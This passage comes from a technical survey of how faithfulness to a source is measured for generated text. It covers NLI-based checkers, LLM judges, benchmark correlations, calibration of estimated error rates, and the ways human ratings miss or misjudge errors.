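4. GPT-4 writes the document again without one of the sentences. If a check finds that the fact no longer follows, the new document counts as not supporting the claim.

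For example, a document that says "The mayor opened the bridge on 4 May" and "The mayor was born on 4 May" supports the claim "The mayor opened the bridge on her birthday". Without the second sentence, the document still mentions the mayor, the bridge and the opening, but no longer supports the claim. A model that only matches topics would get this pair wrong. The developers made further examples by removing sentences from real documents, which brought the artificial examples to 14,000 in total. They also added 21,000 difficult examples from an existing NLI collection.

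The best of the original models, with 770 million parameters, matched GPT-4's accuracy at about one four-hundredth of the cost. Splitting each sentence into separate facts before checking it proved unnecessary.

### Language models as judges

An LLM judge needs no special training. A developer puts the source and the text in a prompt and asks the model whether the source supports the text. The cost adds up quickly if the judge checks every fact separately. *MiniCheck* cites biographies of 110 to 150 words that contain 26 to 41 facts each, so checking every fact against five documents takes 130 to 205 comparisons per biography.

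A researcher can ask the judge for one overall verdict or for answers to several narrow questions. In *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models*, Priyanka, Delbru and colleagues (2026) used BinEval, a method that asks narrow questions, on texts written from knowledge graphs, which store facts as triples such as (Aarhus Airport, city served, Aarhus). The judge answered yes or no to three questions about each text: whether all its facts came from the graph, whether its names and values were right, and whether its relations were right. The faithfulness score was the share of questions the text passed. The judge also checked whether the text expressed each triple, to measure omissions. It gave a short explanation with every answer, so a researcher could trace a low score to a particular fault.

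A text that passes two of the three questions scores 0.67, whether it fails the third because of a misspelt name or an invented fact. This score looks like a SummaC score but means something different, and neither is the probability that the text is faithful.

### From correlations to single texts

The comparisons that follow concern human judgements of faithfulness only, not of overall quality.

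*Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov, 2021) introduced the first large benchmark for these metrics, and the results were discouraging. It uses "factuality" to mean support by the article. Crowd workers marked errors sentence by sentence in 2,250 news summaries by systems of the time. Three workers judged each sentence. Kappa was 0.58 among the workers and 0.86 between their majority verdict and an expert's. Sixty per cent of the summaries contained at least one error.

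Errors occurred in 43 per cent of the summaries from one collection, CNN/Daily Mail, and 92 per cent of the one-sentence summaries from the other, XSum. A metric could therefore correlate with the human judgements by giving XSum summaries lower scores, without separating good summaries from bad ones within either collection. To prevent this, Pagnoni and colleagues used partial correlations, which measure the agreement that remains after removing differences between collections and between systems.

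| Metric | Method | Partial Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| FactCC | classifier trained on artificial errors | 0.30 |
| BERTScore, precision | similarity to the article | 0.24 |
| DAE | entailment between parts of sentences | 0.14 |
| ROUGE-1 | words shared with a reference text | 0.10 |
| QAGS | question answering | 0.08 |
| FEQA | question answering | 0.01 |

FEQA shows why the adjustment matters. Its scores correlated with human judgements across the whole benchmark, but hardly at all within a single system's summaries.

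FactCC's partial Pearson correlation with human judgements was 0.36 on CNN/Daily Mail but only 0.07 on XSum. Pagnoni and colleagues suspected that FactCC had trouble with content from outside the article, which is common in XSum summaries. Their breakdown by type of error does not clearly support this explanation, because it showed that FactCC's scores were fairly sensitive to such content.

The ranking of metrics also depended on the measure used to compare them. *BUMP* (2022) tested metrics on pairs of summaries that were identical except for one error. Q² and FactCC were the worst at giving the faulty summary the lower score, behind even ROUGE and BLEU, but ranking the metrics by ROC-AUC over all the summaries gave a different order.

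*TRUE* (2022) argued for testing metrics on single texts. Earlier work had mostly reported system-level correlations, which do not help a developer decide whether to show a particular text to a user. *TRUE* converted 11 collections of summaries, chatbot replies, paraphrases and factual claims to yes-or-no labels and used ROC-AUC to measure how well each metric separated faithful texts from unfaithful ones. The table leaves out two collections because SummaC's classifier was trained on related data.

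| Metric | Average ROC-AUC (%) | Lowest (%) | Highest (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLI on whole texts, 11 billion parameters | 81.5 | 72.7 | 89.4 |
| SummaC, simple version | 81.4 | 71.3 | 89.1 |
| Q² with larger models | 80.7 | 68.7 | 89.7 |
| QuestEval | 71.4 | 56.3 | 84.1 |
| FactCC | 66.7 | 55.3 | 76.4 |
| Average of the top three | 86.0 | 76.6 | 91.2 |

The large NLI model did as well on whole texts as SummaC did on sentence pairs, so a larger model can also make up for longer input. A smaller model trained on the same examples averaged 76.8 per cent. The three best metrics all did worse when the source was longer than 200 tokens.

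Averaging the top three scores helped because the metrics often failed on different texts, but every metric missed some of the same errors. For example, one source explained that "philately" is the English version of a French word, but a chatbot called it "actually a french word".

The human labels also contained mistakes. Of 80 texts where all three metrics disagreed with the human label, 35 had a wrong label, compared with 10 in a random sample of 100. So when several good metrics disagree with the human label, the label is fairly often wrong, and reported accuracies somewhat understate how good the metrics are.

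### Equal accuracy, different verdicts

By 2025 the usual test was LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark that *MiniCheck* introduced. It combines existing datasets in which people labelled whether a document supports a claim. Most of the claims come from language models rather than older summarisers.

In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) tested five checkers on it. Two were LLM judges, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and three were MiniCheck models, the largest of which was Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B. The best two had almost the same balanced accuracy, 77.4 per cent for Bespoke-MiniCheck and 76.2 per cent for GPT-4 Turbo. Their order reversed, to 76.7 and 76.9 per cent, when the scores were recalculated with one of the collections divided into its four parts.

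Results on individual collections vary widely around such averages. Bespoke-MiniCheck's balanced accuracy was 89.5 per cent on one collection and 60.0 per cent on another, whose claims came from answers to experts' questions.

The two checkers also flagged different claims. Godbole and Jia measured the overlap by dividing the number of claims that both flagged as unsupported by the number that at least one flagged. If each checker flags 100 claims and they have 60 in common, the overlap is 60 out of 140, or 43 per cent. The overlap was below 50 per cent in 5 of the 14 collections and below 65 per cent in 9. A developer who reads the flagged claims to learn what a system gets wrong could reach different conclusions with each checker.

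One reason is that balanced accuracy averages two rates, so checkers with different rates can have the same average. The next table covers six systems' summaries of broadcast interviews, in which people found 19.5 per cent of the claims unsupported.

| Checker | Balanced accuracy (%) | Unsupported claims flagged (%) | Supported claims flagged (%) | All claims flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 68.5 | 40.7 | 3.7 | 11 |
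| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | 72.1 | 52.5 | 8.4 | 17 |
| MiniCheck-RoBERTa | 68.8 | 62.7 | 25.1 | 32 |

GPT-4 Turbo and MiniCheck-RoBERTa have almost the same balanced accuracy, but they would give a company very different estimates of its error rate. GPT-4 Turbo's estimate would be about half the true rate, and MiniCheck-RoBERTa's would be well over one and a half times the true rate.

The mistakes are larger for whole summaries, because a single flagged claim makes a summary count as unfaithful. For one of the six systems, people found an unsupported claim in 49 per cent of the summaries. The figure was 19 per cent with GPT-4 Turbo and 79 per cent with MiniCheck-RoBERTa.

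### Why error rates go wrong in both directions

The bias also depends on the system under test. If e is the true share of unsupported claims, h the share of those that the checker flags, and a the share of supported claims that it wrongly flags, then

share flagged = e × h + (1 − e) × a

Suppose a checker flags 70 per cent of unsupported claims (h = 0.70) and 15 per cent of supported ones (a = 0.15). If 10 per cent of a good system's claims are unsupported, the checker flags 20.5 per cent of them all, about twice the true rate. If 50 per cent of a bad system's claims are unsupported, it flags 42.5 per cent, which is too few. The true rates differ by 40 points, but the flagged rates differ by only 22. The checker's h and a are the same for both systems, and only the mix of claims differs.

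In practice h and a also change from one collection to the next. Godbole and Jia found that checkers overestimated error rates in some collections and underestimated them in others, with no way to know in advance which would happen. They also found that checkers favoured copied wording and tended to miss valid support when they split a long document.

A checker with a constant bias would still rank systems correctly. Godbole and Jia tested whether checkers do so in practice by taking every pair of systems in eight collections and seeing whether people's judgements and the checker's agreed on the significance of the difference in error rate. GPT-4 Turbo gave the wrong result for 26 per cent of pairs and Bespoke-MiniCheck for 20 per cent.

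In each of these mistakes, the checker either found a significant difference that people's labels did not show or missed one that they did. No checker found the worse system significantly better. On the interview summaries, people's labels showed no significant difference between any two of the six systems, but GPT-4 Turbo found one in 5 of the 15 pairs. On a set of meeting summaries, people's labels showed five significant differences, and Bespoke-MiniCheck missed all of them. With so few summaries per system, some disagreement of this kind would occur even between two groups of human labellers.

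The best checker for single claims was not necessarily the best for ranking systems. Godbole and Jia also calculated Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are the same and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. GPT-3.5 Turbo had a balanced accuracy of 72.2 per cent, well below Bespoke-MiniCheck's 76.7, but its average tau over six collections was higher, at 0.80 against 0.67. GPT-4 Turbo had the highest average tau, at 0.84. In a collection with six systems, a tau of 0.84 means that about one pair is in the wrong order, and 0.67 means that two or three are.

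### Calibrating on human labels

Godbole and Jia recommend having people label some claims in the new setting and adjusting the checker to match. Most checkers score claims from 0 to 1, and the usual rule is to flag those below 0.5. One can instead set the threshold so that the checker flags the same share of claims as people found unsupported.

They tried this with Bespoke-MiniCheck on the four parts of RAGTruth, a collection of language-model outputs. They set the threshold on one system's claims and measured the error on the other five. The table gives the average difference, in percentage points, between the estimated and true error rates.

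| Material | Usual threshold | Threshold that matches the human error rate | Threshold with the highest balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail summaries | 3.9 | 1.9 | 14.8 |
| Recent news summaries | 3.0 | 2.3 | 10.2 |
| Answers to search questions | 14.4 | 3.4 | 20.2 |
| Texts written from Yelp data | 15.4 | 6.0 | 19.3 |

Matching the human error rate helped in all four cases. Tuning for balanced accuracy made the estimates much worse, probably because that measure gives the rare unsupported claims as much weight as all the supported ones combined. The threshold with the best balanced accuracy flags many supported claims to catch a few more unsupported ones.

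Some LLM judges return only a yes or a no, so there is no threshold to move. The alternative is to solve the formula above for e:

e = (share flagged − a) / (h − a)

For GPT-4 Turbo and the interview summaries, this gives (0.11 − 0.037) / (0.407 − 0.037), or about 20 per cent, very close to the true rate. But this is an easy case, because h and a come from the same summaries. When Godbole and Jia estimated h and a from one system and applied them to others, the method reduced the error for the search answers from 14.4 points to 7.2 but raised it for the CNN/Daily Mail summaries from 3.9 to 15.3.

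It failed when the estimates came from the most faithful system. That system made too few unsupported claims to estimate h reliably, and the average error on the CNN/Daily Mail summaries rose to 65.6 points. It is therefore safer to include a system that makes many mistakes when calibrating a checker.

### Agreement among the metrics

Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, compared metrics on responses from 37 language models with between 125 million and 70 billion parameters. Correlations between the metrics were mostly weak, which suggests that they do not all measure faithfulness. One meant to measure consistency had a moderate negative correlation with GPT-4's verdicts on some chatbot replies.

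They also compared the metrics with human labels on five sets of responses. In the table, Critic is an NLI classifier trained on dialogue, Knowledge-BERTScore measures similarity to the source, and UniEval is a pretrained evaluator. The table uses two scales because GPT-4 and Critic give yes-or-no verdicts and the others give graded scores, so the averages are only roughly comparable. Random guessing would score 0.50 to 0.56 on weighted F1 and 0.50 on the area under the precision–recall curve.

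| Metric | Scale | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | weighted F1 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Critic | weighted F1 | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.83 |
| Combination of all five others | precision–recall area | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.96 |
| Q² | precision–recall area | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| Knowledge-BERTScore | precision–recall area | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.83 |
| UniEval consistency | precision–recall area | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.65 |

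GPT-4 was the most reliable, mainly because it had no very bad results. Each of the others did well on some datasets but scored near or below chance on others. Critic, for example, did well on dialogue similar to its training data but scored below chance on a different collection of dialogue and questions.

This evidence is narrower than the use of 37 models makes it seem. The human labels came from existing collections of responses, and none of the 37 models' outputs had human labels. Those outputs can therefore show how the metrics relate to one another, but not which of them is right.

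UniEval and Knowledge-BERTScore also seemed better than they were on two sets of chatbot replies. Both metrics labelled every reply as unfaithful. Most of the replies were unfaithful, so their labels largely matched those of GPT-4 and Critic, although neither metric had separated faithful replies from unfaithful ones.

The metrics also scored refusals differently. Google's Gemma models often declined to answer, which gave them low scores on Knowledge-BERTScore and higher ones from Critic and GPT-4. A refusal shares few words with the source but makes no unsupported claims.

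### Unsupported additions in 2026

Two studies from 2026 both point to a weakness in scoring text that adds something without contradicting the source ("neutral" text in NLI terms).

In *Faithful by Design*, Williams (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash write 1,800 clinical trial summaries for doctors, patients and insurers. A small NLI classifier compared each sentence with the trial's record, and the metric was the average entailment probability. One annotator rated 51 of the summaries from 1 to 3 on six aspects of faithfulness.

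The metric had a Spearman correlation of 0.30 with the combined ratings (95 per cent confidence interval 0.03 to 0.53), so the true relation could be anywhere from negligible to fairly strong. The most common fault was claims that went beyond the trial data. Ratings on this aspect averaged 1.55 out of 3, and their correlation with the metric was −0.06, practically zero.

Williams explains that a plausible invented claim can get a normal entailment score because it does not contradict the record, but a likelier cause is that the classifier worked poorly on this material. A working classifier should call such a claim neutral and give it a low entailment probability, although Williams's explanation would suit a metric based on the absence of contradiction. The classifier's average entailment probability was between 0.16 and 0.25 for all three models, which suggests that it failed to recognise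 support for many sentences that had it. The premise was the whole trial record, and Laban and colleagues had found that comparing summary sentences with a whole document gave a balanced accuracy of only 57.4 per cent with a classifier trained on MultiNLI alone.

Another reason for doubt is that summaries with higher contradiction scores tended to get better ratings for balanced reporting (interval 0.22 to 0.66). Perhaps summaries that mentioned unfavourable results contained more sentences that the classifier scored as contradictory. Whatever the reason, a developer who tried to lower the contradiction score could end up with more one-sided summaries.

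The graph-to-text study by Priyanka and colleagues used two LLM judges, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, instead of an NLI classifier. People checked 220 texts that two systems wrote from the same 110 graphs. One system was T5-large, an older model trained for this task, and the other was Nemotron-3-Ultra, a recent general model prompted with a few examples.

| System | Unfaithful texts according to people | Flagged by DeepSeek (correctly) | Flagged by GLM (correctly) |
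|---|---|---|---|
| T5-large | 14 | 21 (11) | 14 (11) |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 9 | 6 (1) | 2 (0) |

The two systems made different kinds of errors. T5-large garbled names and reversed relations, and DeepSeek caught all ten of these errors while GLM caught eight. Nemotron's nine errors were all plausible additions that were not in the graph. T5-large made three errors of this kind, and the judges flagged only one of the twelve. Both judges caught most omissions. T5-large left out at least one triple in 11 texts, of which DeepSeek caught 10 and GLM 9.

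These blind spots distort the comparison between systems. People labelled 14 of T5-large's texts and 9 of Nemotron's as unfaithful, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GLM labelled 14 and 2 as unfaithful. The judges' scores are good evidence that Nemotron contradicts its source less often than T5-large, but not that it keeps to its source.

The true detection rates may be even lower. One author labelled the texts, and a second made the final decisions after reading the judges' explanations, which could have biased those decisions towards the judges' verdicts. The figures also omit any error that both the annotator and the judges missed.

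Neither study shows whether the strongest judges of 2026 do as well as people. Williams used a small classifier, and Priyanka and colleagues used two light models with their reasoning mode turned off. A judge that works through each claim step by step might catch more additions. But the texts were only a few sentences long, with at most seven triples to check, so finding an addition should have been easier than in a long report.

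## Why a consistent text may not be rated a good one

A summary can report an article accurately and still be dull, confusing or beside the point. People who give a text one overall score weigh these faults along with its accuracy, so a metric can match their judgements of faithfulness and still predict their overall ratings poorly. People also overlook errors, so a text full of mistakes can get a high rating.

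### What goes into an overall rating

A holistic rating combines relevance, coverage, fluency, interest and consistency, weighted differently depending on the task. Readers mainly need a dosage leaflet to be right, but they want a bedtime story to be interesting, and it may have no source to be consistent with.

Raters seldom state how much weight they give each quality of a text, but researchers can estimate it. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had crowd workers rate 900 texts from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. The texts were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by language models of the time. A second group of workers checked the same texts for ten types of error, some based on Grice's maxims. The researchers then used regression to estimate how much each type of error lowered the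 overall score.

Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall rating most. Factual errors and unfaithfulness (misrepresenting the request) lowered it much less. Four error types had no weight, but they were also the rarest, and the regression method (Lasso) shrinks small effects to zero. In Lasso's usual form, with the setting that Hosking and colleagues chose, an error found in 1 per cent of texts would get no weight even if it lowered the rating by a full point, so the zeros are weak evidence about rare faults such as harmful content. Factual errors were about three times as common as refusals, so their weight was shrunk less, and shrinkage does not explain why it was low.

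Workers who checked for errors found that Falcon 40B misrepresented the request in 8.1 per cent of cases and MPT 30B in 3.1 per cent, yet other workers gave the two models almost equal overall ratings, at 3.79 and 3.76. The workers who had checked for errors rated MPT higher overall, by 3.77 to 3.66. Almost every type of error also correlated more strongly with their overall ratings than with those of the other workers. How much errors count in an overall rating therefore depends partly on what raters do beforehand.

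Evaluators also differ in how they weigh criteria. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026), which models how evaluators combine scores on separate criteria into an overall score, points out that people tend to have individual preferences, while a single LLM judge applies the same preferences in every evaluation. The judge's preferences may not be typical of people's. *Uncovering Factor Level Preferences to Improve Human-Model Alignment* (2024) found that language models prioritised some factors differently from people, even when the models' overall performance looked strong.

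### From consistency to quality in numbers

Suppose that a metric has a correlation of 0.6 with people's consistency ratings, and that those ratings have a correlation of 0.5 with overall quality. If the metric is related to quality only through consistency, its expected correlation with quality is the product:

0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30

The metric then accounts for 9 per cent of the variance in overall ratings. If the scores are normally distributed, it would score the better of two random texts higher about 60 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent by chance. Even a perfect measure of consistency would have a correlation of 0.5 with overall ratings and would score the better text higher about 67 per cent of the time.

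The condition "only through consistency" matters a great deal. Without it, the formula is

r(M, Q) = r(M, C) × r(C, Q) + p × √( (1 − r(M, C)²) × (1 − r(C, Q)²) )

where M is the metric, C consistency and Q quality. The partial correlation p measures how far the metric and quality still go together among texts that are equally consistent. With the numbers above, the second term is p × 0.69, so the correlation with quality could in principle lie anywhere from −0.39 to 0.99. If the metric also happens to favour fluent text and p is 0.3, the result is 0.51, slightly better than a perfect consistency measure. A high correlation with overall ratings is therefore no proof that a metric measures consistency well.

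Consistency can explain differences in quality only where texts differ in consistency, so the correlation between the two depends on which texts are compared. If the spread of consistency scores halved and nothing else changed, a correlation of 0.5 would drop to 0.28. As systems make fewer errors and their scores vary less, the same metric should become a weaker guide to which text people prefer.

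### Four ratings of the same summaries

SummEval has no overall rating, but its four separate ratings show how far consistency goes together with other qualities. Fabbri and colleagues told annotators that a coherent summary should build from sentence to sentence and not be "a heap of related information". Fluency was about the grammar and formatting of single sentences. Relevance meant including only the important content, and annotators took off marks for redundancy. These are some of the experts' average scores:

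| Summaries | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEUSUM | 3.22 | 4.98 | 4.90 | 3.82 |
| BART | 4.18 | 4.94 | 4.90 | 4.25 |
| GPT-2, not trained for the task | 3.63 | 3.40 | 3.97 | 3.30 |
| Reference texts | 3.26 | 4.47 | 4.79 | 3.77 |

NEUSUM copies sentences from the article, so it rarely misstates anything, but the sentences may not fit together. GPT-2 invented far more and still scored higher for coherence. Twelve of the 17 sets of summaries averaged above 4.8 for consistency, so a perfect faithfulness metric would give them nearly the same score, even though their coherence scores ranged from 3.20 to 4.18.

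The reference texts scored worse on consistency than the output of most systems. Many of the references contained links and teasers for other articles, which the experts counted as invented content.

In *MENLI*, Chen and Eger (2022) correlated NLI-based metrics with all four ratings. They used two classifiers, NLI-D and NLI-R, built on different language models and trained on different collections of data. They tried five ways of combining the three NLI probabilities, none of which scored neutral text above entailed text. For comparing a summary directly with its article, the best combination was −P(contradiction).

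The next table gives Kendall's tau across the 17 sets. The first column of numbers, calculated from the experts' average ratings, shows how closely consistency matches each of the other aspects. Kendall's tau follows the same product rule as above, so one can also calculate the tau NLI-D would have with each of those aspects if it were related to them only through consistency.

| Aspect | Experts' consistency ratings | NLI-D, expected | NLI-D, actual | NLI-R, actual |
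|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 1 | – | 0.65 | 0.24 |
| Fluency | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Relevance | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| Coherence | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.22 |

NLI-D comes close to the expected values, so it seems to measure consistency and to match the other ratings about as closely as their link with consistency allows. NLI-R matches relevance better than consistency, although neither its name nor its formula suggests this. But with only 17 sets, a tau below about 0.35 could easily be due to chance, and so could much of the difference between the two classifiers.

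Chen and Eger also tested versions that compare a summary with reference texts. These matched the consistency ratings well and, "somewhat surprisingly", the fluency ratings. NLI-D had a tau of 0.71 with consistency and 0.57 with fluency when its scores were averaged over the references. But NLI metrics were poor at detecting bad grammar in Chen and Eger's tests on translations, mostly doing no better than guessing when one version had jumbled words, a typo or a verb that disagreed with its subject.

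The most likely reason the metric correlates with fluency is that the systems that invented the most also wrote the worst. The experts' consistency and fluency ratings have a tau of 0.59, so a metric with 0.71 for consistency should reach about 0.42 for fluency even if it doesn't measure grammar. That accounts for most of the metric's 0.57 for fluency, and chance may account for the rest. The correlation could vanish on a newer set of systems that all write fluently.

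### Facts changed on purpose

Even two ratings with "consistency" in their names can be unrelated. This happens in model editing, where researchers change a single fact in a language model without retraining it. If they edit a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, an article it writes should be consistent with the new location and with everything that has not changed, such as the year the tower was finished.

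Rosati, Gonzales and colleagues (2024), in *Long-form evaluation of model editing*, had computer science students rate 72 passages on a seven-point scale. The students rated "edit consistency", which meant agreement with the new fact, and "factual consistency", which meant agreement with the old ones. They also rated whether the passages contradicted themselves or each other, stayed on topic and sounded natural. A third of the passages came from a model that the researchers had edited with ROME, a well-known method, a third came from the same model before editing, and the researchers wrote the rest.

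The edited model came close to the human writers on edit consistency but was rated lower than the unedited model on most other aspects. Someone who looked only at edit consistency would have called the method a success.

The automatic measures were just as uneven. An existing consistency measure, which compares a model's text with Wikipedia articles, had a Spearman correlation of 0.06 with the ratings of factual consistency. An NLI score, P(entailment) − P(contradiction), had a correlation of 0.68 with edit consistency, but this second test was easier because the classifier only had to decide whether a passage supported one short statement.

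The students did not agree closely with one another. Krippendorff's alpha was about 0.35 over all questions and 0.55 for edit consistency. On the assumptions used earlier for Mersinias and Mahowald's raters, the ceiling for edit consistency is about √0.55, or 0.74, so 0.68 is close to the best these ratings allow. Disagreement among the students is not enough to explain the existing measure's 0.06 on factual consistency. Plain word overlap (ROUGE) reached 0.46 on the same ratings, so they contained a signal that the existing measure missed.

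The usual automatic measure of fluency did even worse in one sense, because its correlation with naturalness was negative (−0.57). The measure rises with the variety of word sequences in a text, so the students tended to find more varied passages less natural. Rosati and colleagues list this among the moderately positive results, but a developer who used the measure as intended would have tended to choose the less natural text.

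### Errors that readers miss

Human ratings, which have served as the standard so far, can also be wrong, especially about facts, because checking a fact takes more effort than noticing style.

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave language models hidden instructions about tone, including one to answer "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" and another to sound cautious and unsure. Crowd workers checked the resulting texts for errors, and the researchers carefully checked a sample themselves. The table excludes refusals.

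| Tone | Factual errors: workers (%) | Factual errors: researchers (%) | Unfaithful: workers (%) | Unfaithful: researchers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hesitant | 7.1 | 12.5 | 8.5 | 14.6 |
| Ordinary | 4.3 | 20.3 | 5.0 | 15.2 |
| Assertive | 2.2 | 24.6 | 2.6 | 19.3 |

Even if every error the workers marked was real, they found only about a fifth of the factual errors in the ordinary texts and a tenth of those in the assertive ones. They also ranked the three tones in the reverse of the researchers' order, finding the most factual errors in the hesitant texts, where the researchers found the fewest. Hosking and colleagues noticed that the hesitant texts tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong.

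The researchers' percentages are consistent with samples of only about 50 to 60 texts per tone, so the differences between tones could be due to chance. The researchers also knew what they were testing, which could have biased the results. But neither the small samples nor this bias could plausibly explain the difference between 2.2 and 24.6 per cent.

The workers had instructions to look up facts on Google or Wikipedia. They earned £0.60 for each pair of texts, and median pay was over £13 an hour. This implies that a typical worker spent less than three minutes on a pair, which is a short time to check two texts for seven kinds of error.

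Texts that people perceived as more assertive also got higher overall quality ratings, with a correlation of 0.68. This does not show that assertiveness raises ratings, since people may perceive a text as assertive because it is good. If an assertive tone does raise ratings, a faithfulness metric that correctly gives a low score to a confident but mistaken text will not match the human ratings.

A rater's general impression of a text can also affect their ratings of single aspects. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed workers a text that answered a different request. The workers rightly called it irrelevant, but they also marked it as less factual and more self-contradictory, even though the mismatch could not have affected either.

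In SummEval, crowd workers' scores had almost no correlation with the experts'. One summary was accurate but said that an incident "was caught on camera camera camera". Experts gave it 5.0 for consistency and 1.7 for fluency. Crowd workers gave it 3.2 and 2.8, marking it down for consistency even though it was accurate. Fabbri and colleagues suggest that the workers' overall view of a summary influenced their scores on all four dimensions.

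In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), two people marked errors in the same longer texts. They marked similar numbers, 176 and 154, but their marks overlapped little, with an F1 score of 0.20 under strict matching and 0.34 under looser matching. If all the marks were real errors and the two people worked independently, each found only about a third of the errors. Alternatively, many of the marks may have been mistaken or a matter of taste. Either would be a problem for anyone using the marks to test a metric.

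Access to the evidence also affects ratings. *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?* (2025) reports that people rated descriptions with the wrong colour or type of object significantly lower when they could see the picture. Seeing the picture did not affect multimodal language models' ratings in the same way.

Labels for whole texts can also hide faults in single sentences. *Averaging Bias* (2026) argues that human faithfulness labels for summaries are not accurate for every sentence. Its evidence comes from LLM judges, so the researchers first tested the judges against a person who labelled 492 sentences from 100 summaries without seeing the existing labels. The most accurate judge, Qwen3-32B, gave a different label from this person on 10 to 14 per cent of sentences.

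If its mistakes were independent, a judge that is wrong about one sentence in ten would find a false error in 41 per cent of perfectly faithful five-sentence summaries. *Averaging Bias* therefore calculates how many mistakes its method can tolerate. The limits are 17.5 and 32.2 per cent of sentences on two collections, and the method can tolerate any error rate below 50 per cent on two others. All the judges stayed below these limits, although the comparison assumes that one person's labels are correct.

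### Whose mistake a disagreement is

When a metric flags a text that human raters accepted, either the metric or the raters may be wrong. Which is more likely depends on how carefully the raters checked the text.

Of the assertive texts, 19.3 per cent were unfaithful, but the workers marked only 2.6 per cent as unfaithful. Even if all those marks were correct, about 17 per cent of the texts they passed were unfaithful. If a checker flags 70 per cent of unfaithful texts and 15 per cent of faithful ones, and its mistakes are unrelated to the workers', it would be right about 49 per cent of the time when it flags a text the workers passed. If careful experts had caught nine in ten of the unfaithful texts instead, it would be right only about 10 per cent of the time when it flags a text they passed, so the disagreement would probably be the checker's mistake.

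Real data can look like the first case, as the human labels in *TRUE* did where three good metrics all disagreed with them. To find out whether the metric or the ratings are at fault, a developer can have someone recheck a sample of the disagreements against the source, with plenty of time. The developer can also check whether the disagreements follow tone. If the flagged texts that people pass are mainly the confident ones, there is reason to suspect the ratings. If other metrics match the same ratings much better, as ROUGE did for the edited models, the metric is more likely to be at fault.

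If the human score was for overall quality, it may differ from the consistency score without either being wrong. A checker that gives NEUSUM's summaries full marks for faithfulness is right, and so is a reader who finds them disjointed.

### Inferences that people accept

Sometimes an automatic judge and human raters disagree about a text even though neither has misread it, because they apply different standards for what a faithful text may add. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026) studied this using interviews with eight mathematics teachers. Five language models wrote one sentence about each of 712 excerpts from the transcripts. Their instructions were to express what the speaker was trying to convey and "not repeat or summarize the exact wording".

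Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, scored all the sentences for faithfulness, correctness and coherence, among other things. Three trained people rated each sentence in a sample of 60 for accuracy, preservation of nuance, and coherence. The table shows some of the largest disagreements between the human and model scores, both from 1 to 5. The human score is the average over the three aspects. Claude's score is for faithfulness in the first three rows and for correctness in the last.

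| What the speaker said | The model's interpretation, in brief | People | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Right, right, oh my god, that's a lot" | The interviewer is astonished | 4.89 | 2.00 |
| "Because it gave me a negative, and then some support" | The unreliable system was frustrating | 4.22 | 2.00 |
| "Mmm, for math teacher. Yeah, okay" | The speaker has extensive teaching experience | 2.22 | 5.00 |
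| "So we're talking about a PD that" | The interviewee discusses professional development | 2.44 | 5.00 |

In the first two rows, the judge took off marks because the sentence added something the speaker had not said outright, but people thought the inference was right. In the last row, the model did little more than spell out an abbreviation, and the judge gave it full marks. People saw the remark as a change of subject with hardly anything to interpret.

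Han and colleagues describe the third row as another case where the judge rewarded closeness to the text's wording. But "extensive experience" does not appear in the quoted words, so it may instead be an unsupported addition that the judge missed. If so, the judge was not simply too literal, because it faulted two reasonable inferences but accepted a doubtful one.

The judge's coherence score was no use for comparing single sentences, because 59 of the 60 got the maximum. Han and colleagues found that it best predicted the five models' ranking by overall human rating, but the models' average coherence scores all lay between 4.88 and 5.00. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest average, and its answers often broke off mid-sentence, so much of the apparent agreement with human ratings may come from one model's technical fault.

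The judge's faithfulness scores could mislead someone choosing a model. Llama 4 Scout tied for the lowest human rating for accuracy, 3.25, but the judge gave it 4.82 for faithfulness. Gemini got a higher rating from people, 3.61, but a lower one from the judge, 3.73. Across the five models, the combined human and automatic scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.60, but five models are too few to distinguish this from zero (p = 0.28).

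The judge was not clearly wrong about the astonished interviewer, either. Under a strict definition of entailment, "oh my god, that's a lot" does not imply astonishment, because the speaker might have been sarcastic or just polite. Under the looser definition, which requires only that a hypothesis is most likely true, it does. The models were instructed to go beyond the speaker's wording, so a judge that applies the strict definition will give lower scores to models that follow their instructions. A stronger judge might interpret the interviews better, but a developer would still have to specify how much inference the task allows.

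## When a score follows copying and length instead of consistency

Summaries that copy whole sentences from an article are usually faithful to it, so a metric that measured only copying would agree fairly often with human ratings of faithfulness. Some trained metrics seem to rely partly on copying, and they do badly when the systems being compared mostly paraphrase.

### What makes a correlate spurious

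Durmus and colleagues define the problem in terms of two sets of texts. A feature S(x, y) is a spurious correlate if it correlates with the human score H(x, y) in the set that researchers use to evaluate metrics, but not in a second set that someone has carefully built to break the link. A metric F is spuriously correlated with S if both of these conditions hold:

1. F agrees closely with H on the first set but not on the second.
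2. F still correlates with S on the second set.

In their example, a test set for chatbots contains only professional writing and ungrammatical nonsense. A simple grammar checker would separate good replies from bad ones almost perfectly but would be useless for choosing between two grammatical replies.

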